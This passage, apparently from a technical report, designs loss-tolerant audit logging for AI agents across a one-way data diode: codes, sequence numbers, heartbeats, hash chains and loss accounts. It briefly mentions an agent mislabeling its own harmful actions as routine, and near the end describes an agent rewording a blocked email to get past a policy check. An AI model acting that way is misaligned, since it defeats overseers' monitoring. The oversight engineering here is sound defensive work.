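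It is hard to decide which records are important before anyone knows what an investigation will need. A routine-looking file read may turn out to be the first step of a theft. The agent must also have no say in the decision, because it could label its own harmful actions as routine. Fixed rules based on event type, applied by logging software the agent can't change, prevent that mislabeling but can still misjudge which records will matter. Since the example site has plenty of bandwidth, it should protect every record well and reserve special treatment for copies meant to outlast long outages.

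### Copies or codes

Codes are far better against scattered losses, and they add fewer packets for the receiver to handle. Copies are better in several other situations.

A slow stream is one case for sending a second copy of each record instead of coding across a block. If the site put its important records in separate blocks, a block of 100 would take 43 seconds to fill at 2.3 records a second. A second copy can be sent half a second after the first, however few records there are.

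Copies also do well when bursts are the main problem and there is bandwidth to spare. Badr and colleagues compare codes at 100 per cent overhead. After a burst of 11 packets, a conventional code such as Reed–Solomon takes up to 21 packets to recover everything, because it has to solve for all the missing data at once. A plain copy sent 11 packets after the original takes 11, the fewest possible at that overhead. However, two isolated losses 11 packets apart remove a record permanently, so Badr and colleagues also develop codes that handle both bursts and isolated losses.

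Simplicity is another reason to send copies. pydiode, which uses them, has 1,887 lines of Python and needs only the standard library, so an auditor has much less to check than with UDPcast or lidi. To recover from an outage lasting minutes, an error-correction block would have to span longer than the outage, so sending a delayed copy is easier.

The example site's link has enough capacity for both repair packets and a delayed copy. Blocks of 100 records with 40 repair packets, interleaved six at a time, would repair scattered losses and bursts of up to 240 packets within 2.6 seconds. One plain copy sent ten minutes later would replace records lost while the receiver restarts. Together they would bring the traffic to about 556 packets a second, or 5.3 Mbit/s, about half a per cent of the link's capacity.

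## Numbering records so that gaps show

Copies and repair packets won't recover everything, and the receiver can't ask the sender what is still missing. An erasure code's packet headers show which packets a block lacks, but not whether the sending proxy dropped a record before building the block or whether a whole block was lost at the end of a stream. To expose these losses, the sender numbers the records consecutively. A receiver that gets record 1004 and then 1007 knows that 1005 and 1006 are missing.

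### Numbering at the source

A sequence number reveals only losses that happen after the sender assigns it. Suppose a logging program puts records in a queue, the queue overflows and drops 500 of them, and a proxy numbers the rest as it sends them. The receiver gets an unbroken sequence and can't detect the loss. If the logging program had numbered the records before queuing them, the receiver would have seen that 500 numbers were missing.

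IPFIX, a standard that routers use to export records of network traffic, handles discarded records differently depending on the transport protocol. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, 2013) requires a sender that discards records to show the loss in its sequence numbers when it uses SCTP, which can resend lost data. Over UDP, the sequence number counts the records already sent, so a record discarded before sending need not leave a gap. A data diode can't carry SCTP, so a designer who uses IPFIX over one has to add the stricter SCTP rule.

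Assigning a number to a record before writing it can produce false gaps. If a program takes number 1005 for a record and crashes before writing it, the receiver will report a missing record that never existed. For an audit log, this is a much smaller problem than a loss that goes undetected.

### Counting records or packets

Protocols differ in what they number. According to Cisco, versions 5 and 8 of its NetFlow protocol counted flows (traffic records), while version 9 counted packets. IPFIX, which grew out of version 9, counts records again.

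IPFIX counts records rather than packets, so its counter shows how many records are missing when a packet holding several is lost. If a message numbered 1000 carries seven records, the next message should be numbered 1007. If the next one to arrive is numbered 1021, 14 records are missing.

RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) corrects wording in the original IPFIX standard that could be misread. A message's sequence number counts the records sent before that message and excludes its own. Suppose a message numbered 1000 carries seven records and the next, numbered 1007, carries three. A receiver that included each message's own records in the count would expect the second number to be 1003 and would wrongly report four missing records.

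A sequence number that counts records doesn't reveal the loss of a packet that carries none. IPFIX senders transmit templates, which describe the layout of the records, and templates don't increase the count. If the link loses a packet containing only templates, the sequence has no gap, but the receiver may be unable to decode the records that follow. *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9* (Claise, 2004) describes a sequence number that counts packets instead, which would show the loss.

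At the example site, the logging program can number each record and the sending proxy can number each packet. A gap in the record numbers but not in the packet numbers points to a loss before the proxy. If both have gaps, the fault is more likely on the link or in the receiving computer. The cause is hard to identify from one counter alone. Claise lists seven reasons for out-of-sequence IPFIX messages, including an overloaded sender, an overloaded receiver and an attacker injecting false messages. The second number adds eight bytes to a 1,200-byte record.

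### One counter for each source

A single counter for the whole link is easy to check, but only the proxy can assign it, so it can't reveal records lost before they reach the proxy. If each logging program numbers its own records instead, gaps can reveal those losses too. The receiver then needs a list of expected sources, because a source leaves no gap if all its records are lost.

If a sender splits its log messages between two collectors but numbers them all together, each collector sees gaps where the other's messages would be and can't distinguish them from losses. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes this problem and lets the sender number each group of messages separately. A site that filters out routine records before the diode has the same problem, and can solve it by having the filter add its own number to each record it passes on.

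### Wrap-around and restarts

A counter of fixed size eventually returns to zero. A 16-bit counter has 65,536 values, which the example site would use up in less than five minutes. If the receiver was down for five minutes, it would miss about 69,400 records, but the counter would have passed its starting point and the gap would look like about 3,900 records. IPFIX's 32-bit counter would last the site 215 days. The 64-bit counter in Nasdaq's *MoldUDP64 Protocol Specification*, a protocol for broadcasting market data, would last about 2.5 billion years, so the site has no reason to use anything smaller.

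If a logging program restarts and numbers its records from 1 again, the receiver may take the new records for late copies of old ones and discard them. To prevent this, the sender labels each record with an epoch, an identifier that changes at each restart, and the receiver tracks record numbers separately for each epoch.

Kelsey and colleagues require the epoch to increase every time and suggest several ways to generate it. The sender can store a counter on disk and add one at each start. A jump from epoch 7 to epoch 9 then reveals a short run from which nothing arrived. However, restoring the machine from an old backup also restores the old counter, so the sender reuses an epoch. The sender can instead use its start time, which needs no storage but fails if the sender restarts twice within a second or someone sets the clock back. Sending both values covers most of these cases. A sender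 that can't guarantee an increase must always send zero, so that collectors don't rely on the epoch.

Nasdaq's example receiver stops with an error if the session identifier, which serves as an epoch, differs from the expected one. An audit receiver should raise an alert and continue in the new epoch, because records keep arriving whether or not it is running.

### A worked example

Suppose a sender is in epoch 7. It also sends heartbeats, messages at fixed intervals that give the number its next record will have.

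| What arrives | Next number expected | Records known to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1001 to 1004 | 1005 | None |
| Record 1007 | 1008 | 1005, 1006 |
| Heartbeat with next number 1010 | 1010 | 1005, 1006, 1008, 1009 |
| Record 1 of epoch 8 | 2, in epoch 8 | The same four, and possibly more from 1010 onwards |

The receiver detects the first two losses when record 1007 arrives. No later record arrives to reveal that 1008 and 1009 are missing, so without the heartbeat the receiver would not detect those losses. If record 1006 then arrives late, the receiver fills that gap and leaves the others open.

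The restart leaves a different kind of gap because the receiver can't determine how many records are missing, if any. The sender may have created record 1010 and many more after its last heartbeat, or none, and no closing record arrived to show where epoch 7 ended. The receiver therefore has to mark the end of epoch 7 as open. Timestamps put a rough limit on the loss. If the heartbeat left at 12:00:05 and epoch 8 began at 12:00:12, up to seven seconds of records could be missing, or about 1,600 at the site's average rate.

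The sender can shrink the open period from seven seconds to at most one by writing its latest number to disk every second and putting the last saved number in the first record of the new epoch.

### Heartbeats

The diode program lidi sends heartbeats so that the receiver can detect when the sender has disconnected. The sender transmits one every 5 seconds by default, and the receiver prints a warning after 10 seconds without one, according to ANSSI's *Command line parameters*. The fork of lidi sends one every second by default and warns after two seconds without one, according to Lidi's *Timers*.

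Both defaults leave little room for a lost heartbeat. If one is lost, the next arrives two intervals after the last one received, just as the receiver times out. At a loss rate of one packet in 1,000, the link would lose about 17 of the 17,280 heartbeats that lidi sends each day, and each loss could set off a false warning. Waiting three and a half intervals would allow for two lost heartbeats in a row.

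A heartbeat that carries the next sequence number lets a receiver detect losses even when there is little traffic. A heartbeat that only shows the sender is running can't do this. Nasdaq's heartbeats, typically sent once a second, carry the number in the same header as data packets, with a message count of zero. The number matters most for quiet sources. On a stream of 231 records a second, the next record usually exposes a loss within milliseconds. But an agent that makes ten tool calls and then stops might not produce another record for hours, and without the heartbeat's sequence number, a receiver couldn't detect the loss of the tenth call until then.

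Each logging program should send its own heartbeats. If only the proxy sends them, they show that the proxy and the link are working, but a logging program that crashed looks the same as one with nothing to report. The heartbeats should also pass through the same queue as the records. Otherwise a heartbeat can arrive before records that are still in the queue and make those records look lost.

The receiver needs to keep the next expected number for every source, even while it is switched off, and can do this by saving the numbers to disk. The IPFIX specification (Claise) lets a receiver discard a UDP session's state after a period of silence. An audit receiver that did this would treat the first record after an outage as the start of a new sequence and miss the gap before it.

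### End markers

When a program shuts down normally, it can send an end marker, a final message that closes the epoch. The receiver can then stop checking for heartbeats and rule out any records after the last number.

The end marker can get lost like any other packet. ANSSI warns that it can also arrive before the last of the data, so lidi's receiver uses a timeout (2 seconds by default) to decide when to reset its decoder. To handle both problems, Nasdaq's sender repeats the end marker for a short while in place of heartbeats, and each copy carries the next sequence number. If the marker arrives early, the receiver can tell which records it still has to wait for. In Nasdaq's system, the repeat period is also the last chance to request missing messages, but a receiver behind a diode can't send requests.

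A source leaves no end marker if it crashes, loses power, or has its logging program killed by an intruder. An epoch without an end marker is therefore worth investigating, even if every number up to the last heartbeat has arrived. The receiver should accept only authenticated markers, because a forged one would make a silenced source look like it had shut down normally.

### How long to wait

When a gap appears in the numbers, the receiver may still recover the missing record from a repair packet or second copy that arrives later. Declaring a loss too soon produces false alarms, but waiting until nothing more can arrive may leave the monitor working from incomplete data for many minutes without warning.

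The receiver can avoid the choice by reporting a gap in stages. At the example site, the erasure code repairs what it can within 2.6 seconds, and a plain copy of each record follows after ten minutes. The receiver could mark a record as missing as soon as it detects the gap, alert the monitor if the record hasn't arrived after 3 seconds, and declare it lost after 11 minutes. These times have to match the sender's settings. When records are infrequent, a 3-second limit would cause constant false alarms unless the sender's timer closed unfinished blocks early.

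A missing record may still be recovered later. The program *air gap*, which carries events from the message system Kafka over a one-way link, keeps a list of the gaps it has found. An operator can export the list to a file, copy the file to the sending side and run a second program that transmits the missing events again. The receiver should therefore let a recovered record fill an old gap, but keep note of when the record went missing and when it arrived, because an investigator may need to know what data the monitor had at the time.

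### Hash chains across a gap

Sequence numbers don't prove that a recovered record is genuine. Someone who controls the sending computer could write a harmless record, label it 1006 and send it to fill the gap. A hash chain makes this much harder. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so changing any record breaks its link to the next.

In the worked example, record 1007 contains the hash of record 1006. When 1006 goes missing, the receiver can't check the chain between 1004 and 1007, but it already holds the hash that 1006 must match. If someone later recovers 1006 from the sender's disk, the receiver computes its hash and compares the two. This works even if an intruder has since taken over the sender, because the hash had already crossed the diode and the intruder can't alter it. It doesn't help if the intruder already controlled the logging program when the program created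 the record.

The check works only backwards. Once 1006 has passed, the receiver can use the hash inside it to authenticate 1005. If 1006 is permanently lost, a recovered 1005 can't be checked this way. Finding the correct hash of 1004 inside 1005 doesn't prove that 1005 is genuine, because anyone with a copy of 1004 could compute that hash. There is no later record to check 1008 and 1009 against, so the heartbeat should carry the hash of the latest record along with the next number.

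A hash chain uses no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every link. The sender needs to sign the records, or at least sign a hash at regular intervals. With SHA-256, the chain adds 32 bytes to each record, or 2.7 per cent at the site's record size.

### Signed syslog

Kelsey and colleagues take a different approach in their extension to syslog, a common standard for log messages. The sender transmits the ordinary messages unchanged, then sends a signature block, a message that lists the hashes of up to 99 earlier messages in order, along with the number of the first one and the sender's epoch. A digital signature covers the whole block.

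The receiver matches the hashes against the messages it has. If a hash has no match, its message is missing, and the hash's place in the list gives the message's number. A recovered message can be checked on its own, so record 1005 no longer depends on record 1006. The drawback is delay. The messages carry no sequence number, so the receiver can't see a gap until the block arrives.

For live checking, the receiver keeps two queues. The first holds messages whose signatures haven't arrived. The second holds signed hashes whose messages haven't arrived. If a late message matches one of these hashes, the receiver authenticates it immediately. When the second queue is full, the receiver discards the oldest hash and can never authenticate its message in real time. The site should make this queue large enough for its longest expected repair. The hashes and numbers of the 69,400 records lost in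 a five-minute outage would take less than 3 MB.

Losing a signature block would leave many messages unverified, so the sender can repeat the block. One suggested configuration repeats each block five times, every 30 seconds or every 100 messages. At the site's rate, 100 messages take 0.4 seconds, so all five repeats would go out in about two seconds. A longer outage would cause every copy to be lost. The site would have to raise the message limit and send at least one repeat after ten minutes, with the delayed copies of the records.

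Kelsey and colleagues advise against UDP, mainly because syslog's recommended UDP message is only 480 bytes long, which leaves room for the hashes of nine messages. They prefer TLS, an encrypted connection that normally runs over TCP and so can't cross a diode. But the owner of a diode controls the whole path and can send larger packets. An ordinary Ethernet packet has room for about 25 SHA-256 hashes, so the site would send about nine signature blocks a second. An operator can install the sender's public key on the receiver by hand, which avoids sending it over the link and stops an attacker from substituting another. The standard dates from 2010 and requires support for SHA-1, which is no longer secure, so a new system should copy the structure but use current algorithms.

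### Adapting the Agent Telemetry Protocol

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, combine most of these methods in the Agent Telemetry Protocol (ATP). They designed it to supply records to AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud services, but its numbering would suit records about agents equally well. It works as follows:

1. A software library in the program that produces the records numbers each one within the current epoch and groups them into batches, by default of 256.
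2. It computes a hash of the whole batch, called the batch root, which also covers the root of the previous batch. It signs the result.
3. It saves the batch in a buffer on disk and sends it to a collector.
4. The collector checks the signature, the numbers and the previous root. If all are correct, it stores the batch and sends an acknowledgement. If the previous batch is missing, it rejects the new one.

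On a two-way network, the collector can reasonably reject a batch whose predecessor is missing, because the sender still has the missing batch and can send both again. On a one-way link, one missing batch would make the collector reject every batch after it. If batch 12 goes missing, the collector rejects batch 13, and then rejects batch 14 because batch 13 was never stored. If a batch were lost at noon, the example site could lose the remaining 10 million records of the day.

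A collector behind a diode should instead store any batch with a valid signature and mark any missing numbers before it as a gap. It should keep the previous root recorded in batch 13 so that it can check batch 12 if someone recovers it. It must verify the signature before updating the next expected number. Otherwise, a forged batch with a very high number would create a false gap and make genuine batches look out of date.

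The sender also needs a new rule for deleting batches. ATP keeps each batch until the collector acknowledges it, but acknowledgements can't return across a diode, so the buffer would fill up. The site could delete batches by age instead.

Batches also make each loss larger. ATP's compact records average 18 bytes, so a batch of 256 fits in a few packets. The same number of the site's 1,200-byte records would fill more than 200 packets. If the collector accepts only complete batches, one packet that the erasure code can't rebuild loses all 256 records. ATP's design makes it possible to avoid this because it uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each record and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The receiver can check a single record against the signed batch root if it has the batch's header and eight hashes from the tree. Sending those eight hashes with every record would add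 256 bytes, or 21 per cent, and the collector could then verify and keep each record that arrives.

The software that reads the stored records needs less change. Before passing them on, it labels the requested period "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap". A theorem by He and Yu about events that did not occur relies on the "complete" label. In 30 trials with artificial network drops, the software reported a gap in 28 and truncation in the other two.

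To detect truncation, the collector regularly signs the highest record number it has stored and saves the signed number separately. If someone later deletes the end of the log, the log will no longer match that number. This doesn't reveal records lost on the link, because the collector never received them. To detect those, the receiver has to rely on ATP's state checkpoints, which the sender transmits with its current sequence position and a count of dropped records. These serve as numbered heartbeats, provided the sender transmits them even when it has nothing else to report. None of these checks can detect a record that the program never passed to the library, because that record has no number.

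## Keeping account of what was sent, received and lost

A record that never gets a number leaves no gap, so finding it takes a second count, made where the events happen. If the tools on a server ran 1,000 calls and the logging program numbered 990 records, ten are missing even though the sequence is unbroken. A loss account brings such counts together in two equations, the source balance and the delivery balance:

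created = dropped before numbering + numbered

numbered = received + rebuilt + lost + still awaited

No single machine can observe every term.

| Term | What it counts | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Events that should have a record | The program that carries out the agents' tool calls |
| Dropped before numbering | Events that the logging program discarded | The logging program |
| Numbered | Records with a sequence number | The logging program |
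| Received | Records that arrived in at least one copy | The receiver |
| Rebuilt | Records that the receiver decoded from repair packets | The receiver |
| Lost | Missing records with no copy or repair still due | The receiver |
| Still awaited | Missing records that may yet arrive | The receiver |

Each record belongs under one term only. If the decoder rebuilds a record and a delayed copy arrives ten minutes later, the record stays under "rebuilt".

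The sender can't find out what arrived, so it has to send its own totals across the link. The receiver compares them with its own counts and raises an alarm if they don't match.

The counts also have to be independent. If the receiver calculates "lost" by subtracting the other terms from "numbered", the delivery balance always holds. The receiver should instead count the entries in its list of missing numbers, add that count to the other terms, and check the sum against the sender's total. Likewise, "created" shouldn't come from the logging program, which can't count events it never receives.

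### Expected packets and received packets

The Real-time Transport Protocol (RTP), which carries live audio and video, has a widely used method for counting losses. Schulzrinne, in *RTP*, gives the arithmetic:

expected = highest number received − first number received + 1

lost = expected − received

If the sequence numbers run from 1001 to 1100 and 97 packets arrive, 100 packets were expected and three were lost. The standard's written definition leaves out the "+ 1" that its sample code includes. A programmer who followed the wording would calculate 99 expected packets and report two losses.

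RTP calculates loss by subtracting the number of packets received, including duplicates, from the number expected. If three of 100 packets are lost and three others arrive twice, the receiver counts 100 arrivals and reports no loss. At the example site, which sends a second copy of everything, the same subtraction would give a loss of about minus 20 million records a day. RTP reports a negative loss rate as zero, so the real losses would not show. The site's receiver therefore has to remove duplicates before it counts.

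An RTP receiver also can't tell whether anything went missing after the last packet it got. If every packet from a source is lost during a reporting period, the receiver issues no report on that source. The sender's reports help because they give the total number of packets sent so far. Running totals still work if a report is lost. If one report gives 1,000,000 packets, the next goes missing and the one after gives 1,027,800, the difference is the number of packets sent over both periods.

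RTP's sample code is a poor model for handling outages. It treats a jump of 3,000 or more in the sequence numbers as a possible restart, and resets its loss statistics to zero once two packets arrive with consecutive numbers. That limit allows for a one-minute interruption at 50 packets a second. At the example site's rate, a 13-second outage would be enough to trigger the reset and lose the record of the missing packets. An audit receiver should save the old count and start a new one.

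### Drop counters at the source

IPFIX, the standard for exporting records of network traffic, has a good model for the sender's side. Claise defines optional reports that a router sends at regular intervals. One gives the total messages, records and bytes exported. Another counts packets the router ignored without recording, and a third counts records it made but never sent. Both loss reports include the times of the first and last loss.

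At the example site, every program that can discard a record should keep a similar counter for each reason, such as a full queue or an unreadable record. It should reset the times of the first and last drop at the start of each reporting period. Otherwise, one drop at 09:00 and another at 17:00 would look like a problem that lasted eight hours.

Some diodes slow the source when overloaded, including the one that the vendor Arbit describes in a white paper (2021). This protects the diode's buffers, but records pile up at the source. If the logging program's queue overflows and it loses records before numbering them, only its own drop counter will show the loss.

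Some records are deliberately not sent individually. He and Yu's logging library can run as a separate process that combines routine readings, such as health checks, into a running state and sends only occasional snapshots of it. An account that counts these readings as "created" needs a line for events combined on purpose, or it will not balance.

### Summaries for each interval

Each source can send these totals in a summary once a minute. The summary contains the source's epoch, its first and last record numbers for that minute, the running totals and drop counters, and hashes of the records. All the counts must cover the same events. If a program reads one counter a tenth of a second after another, the account will be off by about 23 records at the site's average rate.

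CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging activity in its customers' cloud accounts, already works in a similar way. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, it delivers a signed digest file every hour that lists the past hour's log files with a hash of each. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* adds that CloudTrail delivers a digest even after an hour with no activity, so a customer can show that there were no log files to deliver. If someone stops logging and restarts it with validation on, the next digest has empty fields in place of the previous digest's details, and an auditor can search for those fields.

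A single hash for a whole minute is compact, but the receiver can check it only if it has all of that minute's records, about 13,900 at the example site. With one hash per record, the receiver can verify the records it has even when others are missing. The per-record hashes take 444 kB a minute, or 2.7 per cent of the site's traffic. A site that already signs each record doesn't need them.

A summary sent straight after its records can be lost in the same outage. The site could send each summary immediately and again after ten minutes, an hour and a day, outside the blocks that protect the records. With 40 servers and no per-record hashes, four copies of every summary would increase the number of packets by 1.2 per cent.

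The summaries also need to be numbered. Kelsey and colleagues' signed syslog scheme gives each signature block a count of the signature blocks sent before it in the same epoch, so the receiver can detect a missing one. The receiver should raise an alarm if a summary fails to arrive or if either equation fails to balance.

### Repairs as an early warning

An operator who watches only residual loss may get no warning that a link is failing, because an erasure code can repair the losses until almost no repair packets are left to spare. The site's blocks of 100 records with 40 repair packets can lose any 40 packets. If losses were independent and rose from one packet in a million to one in ten, the receiver would go from rebuilding 20 records a day to rebuilding 2 million, but a block would fail only about once in 80 years. If the loss rate then doubled to one in five, about 1,100 blocks would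 fail every day.

The same thing happened on a small scale in Story and den Besten's trials of lidi, where a perfect success rate did not show that 93 transfers had lost packets.

RTP's basic loss count doesn't fall when a code repairs a loss. *RTP Control Protocol (RTCP) Extended Report (XR) for Post-Repair Loss Count Metrics* (Huang and Singh, 2015) therefore adds a count of repaired packets and a count of packets that no remaining method can repair. Subtracting both from the basic count gives the number of packets still awaiting repair.

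They also recommend against tying the new counts to clock intervals. In their example, packets 17 and 19 go missing in one interval and the receiver repairs them in the next. Neither report counts them, the first because repair is still possible and the second because their numbers belong to the first interval. The example site can avoid this by assigning each record to the minute it was numbered and keeping that minute's account open for 11 minutes, so that delayed copies have time to arrive.

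The number of packets lost in the day's worst block is more useful to an operator than the total number of repairs. A block that lost 38 packets came close to failing, even if the receiver rebuilt few other records that day. The site could raise an alert whenever a block loses more than 20 packets.

Packet timing can give an even earlier warning. RTP receivers track jitter, a smoothed measure of how much the spacing between packets changes in transit, and Schulzrinne notes that it may rise before congestion causes any loss. On a diode, jitter could reveal a receiving program that keeps pausing, if the program records when it reads each packet. A pause of 0.3 seconds wouldn't overflow even the default buffer at the site's average rate. But the next packet would appear 0.3 seconds late, which would add about 19 milliseconds to the jitter, because the formula gives each new difference a weight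 of one sixteenth.

### One day's account

Suppose each of the site's 40 servers has a gateway program, which carries out and counts the agents' tool calls, and a separate logging program. The day's account covers every record numbered before midnight and closes at 00:11.

| Line | Count |
|---|---|
| Created | 20,000,000 |
| Dropped before numbering | 1,150 |
| Numbered | 19,986,450 |
| Received as a first copy | 19,958,275 |
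| Received only as a delayed copy | 27,760 |
| Rebuilt | 412 |
| Lost | 3 |
| Still awaited | 0 |

The last five lines add up to 19,986,450, so the delivery balance holds. Most of the delayed copies replaced records that the receiver missed during a two-minute restart. The three lost records left a gap in the record numbers but none in the proxy's packet numbers. The proxy's drop counter also reads 3, so the proxy must have discarded them before sending either copy.

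The source balance doesn't hold. The dropped and numbered records add up to 19,987,600, which is 12,400 fewer than the gateways created. The link can't have caused the shortfall, because the servers made all three counts before any record reached it.

The operator breaks the shortfall down by server, minute and tool. Events are missing from all 40 servers, starting at 14:10, and every missing event was a call to the same tool. The site had updated that tool at 14:10, and its new output contained characters that the logging program couldn't parse. The program discarded those events before numbering them, so they left no gap in the sequence, and its drop counter included only events lost to full queues.

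All the heartbeats had arrived on time. A receiver that checked only for gaps would have reported three missing records that day, but 13,553 were missing.

### Testing whether the account is right

A month with no reported losses could mean that the link is excellent or that a counter has stopped working. The site can find out which by causing losses of known size and checking that each one appears on the right line.

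| What the tester does | What the account should show |
|---|---|
| Removes 10 events between a gateway and its logging program | A shortfall of 10 in the source balance |
| Removes 10 numbered records before they reach the proxy | 10 lost |
| Blocks the first copies of 10 records on the link | 10 rebuilt |
| Removes 10 numbered records and sends 10 others an extra time | 10 lost; a result of zero means that duplicates are hiding losses |
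| Blocks every copy of one summary | An alarm, then correct totals from the next summary |
| Stops the receiver for 5 minutes | About 69,000 awaited, then none lost |
| Stops the receiver for 15 minutes | About 69,000 lost |

In the last test, the ten-minute copies of the records from the first five minutes also arrive while the receiver is off, so the site loses both copies.

The tester should compare the record numbers as well as the totals, since a faulty receiver could report the right number of losses but list the wrong records. Story and den Besten used this kind of packet-by-packet comparison to find the few losses that the kernel's overflow counter didn't explain.

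The tester should stop the receiver twice, once by shutting the program down and once by freezing it so that it still appears in the list of running programs. The second test matters because lidi and UDPcast receivers both kept running after transfers had failed. Both times, the alarm has to come from another machine. To keep the live monitor working during the tests, the site can run them on a second receiver, fed from the same fibre through an optical splitter.

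Between these tests, the site can seed the stream with artificial events that travel from gateway to archive. The tester keeps the list of them secret, so that no program on the path can treat them differently, and later removes them from the archive's statistics. If 1,000 seeded events a day all arrive, the loss rate is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. That could still mean 60,000 lost records a day, so seeding is better at finding faults that affect a whole server or type of record. It would have caught the parsing fault only if the seeds had included calls to the updated tool.

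### A copy kept at the source

Counters show how many records are missing, but a full copy on the sending side can show which ones they are and what they contained. The gateways should write this copy themselves. A copy made by the logging program would have lacked the same 12,400 events as the archive, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss.

A person then has to collect the copy and compare it with the archive:

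1. Export a hash of each event, with its sequence number if it has one. At 40 bytes an event, a day's list takes 800 MB, compared with 24 GB for the records themselves.
2. Carry the list to a computer on the receiving side that is separate from the monitor. Story and den Besten warn that moving data by USB drive is insecure. A new write-once disc is safer, and nothing should travel back.
3. Index the archive by hash and go through the source's list in order. Kelsey and colleagues describe a similar method for reviewing stored logs, in which the work of matching messages grows only in proportion to their number.
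4. Sort out the differences. An event missing from the archive should already appear in the account as dropped or lost, and if it doesn't, the account is wrong. A record found only in the archive suggests that someone deleted it at the source or forged it. Two different hashes for the same number mean that one version has changed.
5. Go back for the missing records and add them to the archive, marked with the date of recovery.

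The source has to keep its copy until all of this is finished:

time to keep = time between collections × (1 + failed collections allowed) + time to compare + time to fetch missing records

The source needs to keep its records for 21 days if collections are weekly, one collection may fail, comparison takes three days and fetching takes four. The site's records for that period take up 504 GB. Arbit advises customers to allow twice the daily traffic for each day of storage, which would be about 1 TB. Because the source deletes old records by age, an operator needs a way to suspend deletion when a collection is late or an investigation is under way.

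### What to ask a vendor

Story and den Besten found that commercial vendors don't publish reliability data. What vendors do say about reliability is hard to use. Cogent DataHub's documentation, for example, rates reliability across a hardware diode only as "High".

Arbit gives a mean time between failures of "< 3,75 *10-10 packets", but the meaning of this figure is unclear. It could mean one failure in 3.75 × 10¹⁰ packets, which would be about one every five years at the example site, or a failure probability of 3.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ per packet, which would be one every 133 days. The white paper also doesn't define a failure.

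According to the same white paper, Arbit's automatic error correction covers every service except raw UDP streaming. The paper also lists syslog among the uses of Arbit's UDP service, so a buyer who plans to send logs that way should find out whether they get any correction.

A buyer should ask for:

- the share of packets lost before and after error correction, with the number of packets tested, their size, the sending rate and the length of the test
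- the longest run of lost packets
- the two points between which the vendor measured, and whether the proxies were included
- a list of every place where the equipment can discard data, with a counter for each
- confirmation that the sending side's counters cross the link automatically
- what the receiver does with an incomplete block, and how long after a restart it takes for records to flow again
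- a trial unit, with permission to remove packets deliberately and compare the results with the vendor's counters

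## What residual loss means for the completeness of AI audit records

An auditor usually asks whether the archive holds everything that one agent did, rather than what share of packets arrived. Suppose the example site still loses one record in a million, or 20 a day, after copies and erasure codes have recovered what they can. If each run, an agent's work on one task from start to finish, produces 200 records, the site handles 100,000 runs a day.

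### From missing records to incomplete runs

If losses are independent and the residual loss rate is p, the probability that a run of n records is missing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately n × p when n × p is small. For a run of 200 records and a loss rate of one in a million, that probability is about 0.02 per cent, so about 20 of the day's 100,000 runs are incomplete.

| Residual loss | Missing records | Incomplete runs |
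|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 a day | 18,100 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 a day | 1,980 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 a day | 20 a day |
| 1 in 600 million | 1 a month | 1 a month |

Longer runs are more likely to have a gap, so an agent that works alone for days is the most likely to have an incomplete archive. If each run produced 20,000 records, the site would handle only 1,000 runs a day, but about 20 of them would still be incomplete, which is 2 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent.

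It also matters whether the auditor can tell which runs are incomplete. A gap in the sequence numbers from a server's logging program shows which server's record was lost and roughly when, but not which run the record belonged to. If runs last ten minutes, each of the site's 40 servers has about 17 in progress at any moment, and the missing record could belong to any of the runs on that server. Twenty scattered losses would then put about 350 runs in doubt.

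A second counter fixes this. Each record can carry its run's identifier and its position within the run, and a closing record can give the total. The auditor can then confirm that about 330 of the 350 runs are complete. The server should also number the runs, because a very short run could lose all its records.

### What clustering changes

One act often leaves several records. When an agent deletes a file, the site might log the permission check, the tool call and the result. If each record has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost, independently of the others, the probability of losing all three is 10⁻¹⁸. With three records per act, the site logs about 6.7 million acts a day, so it would lose all three records of an act about once every 400 million years.

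Now suppose that the three records travel next to each other and that losses come in bursts averaging 20 packets. In the simplest Gilbert–Elliott model, the link recovers before each packet with probability r = 0.05, so the chance of losing all three is:

p × (1 − r)² = 10⁻⁶ × 0.95² ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷

About six acts a day would lose all three of their records. If the three records shared one packet, the probability of losing them all would be exactly one in a million. The loss rate is the same in every case, so an auditor who knows only the rate can't tell whether whole acts are missing. Sequence numbers would still show that three records are missing, but not what they contained.

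Spacing helps here as it does with copies. If the three records are 200 places apart in the stream, the chance of losing all three falls to about 10⁻¹⁵. At the site's average rate, 200 places is 0.87 seconds. A slow tool call leaves that much time between the call and its result, but most calls measured in the TraceLab data took less than a second.

An erasure code leaves the remaining losses more clustered, even if the link scatters them. A block of 100 records with 40 repair packets fails only when at least 41 packets go missing, and on average about 29 of those 41 would be records. A site that averages 20 missing records a day would lose none on many days and about 29 at once on others. Interleaving puts neighbouring records in different blocks, so the failure of one block is less likely to remove all the records of one act.

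Clustered losses can also leave fewer runs incomplete. With nearly 700 runs in progress, 20 consecutive records usually come from almost 20 different runs. But if a server sends each run's records in a batch, a burst of losses may remove all 20 from one run. Only that run is then incomplete, though it may be missing a whole episode.

In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent tries to send an email, and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. Without the records of the first attempt and the block, the auditor sees an ordinary approved email and can't tell whether the agent was working around the policy.

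### Which claims survive a gap

Missing records barely affect claims about common events. Suppose the archive shows that the site refused agents permission 400,000 times in a day, or 2 per cent of all records. Whatever the 20 missing records contained, the true number is between 400,000 and 400,020, so the rate is between 2.0000 and 2.0001 per cent.

The same 20 lost records can matter a great deal for rare events. If the archive shows three attempts to read a password file, the true number could be anything from 3 to 23. A total near 23 is extremely unlikely if losses don't depend on what the records contain. An auditor can't always assume that, because receivers drop packets when they are busy, and an agent that makes many calls in quick succession adds to their load.

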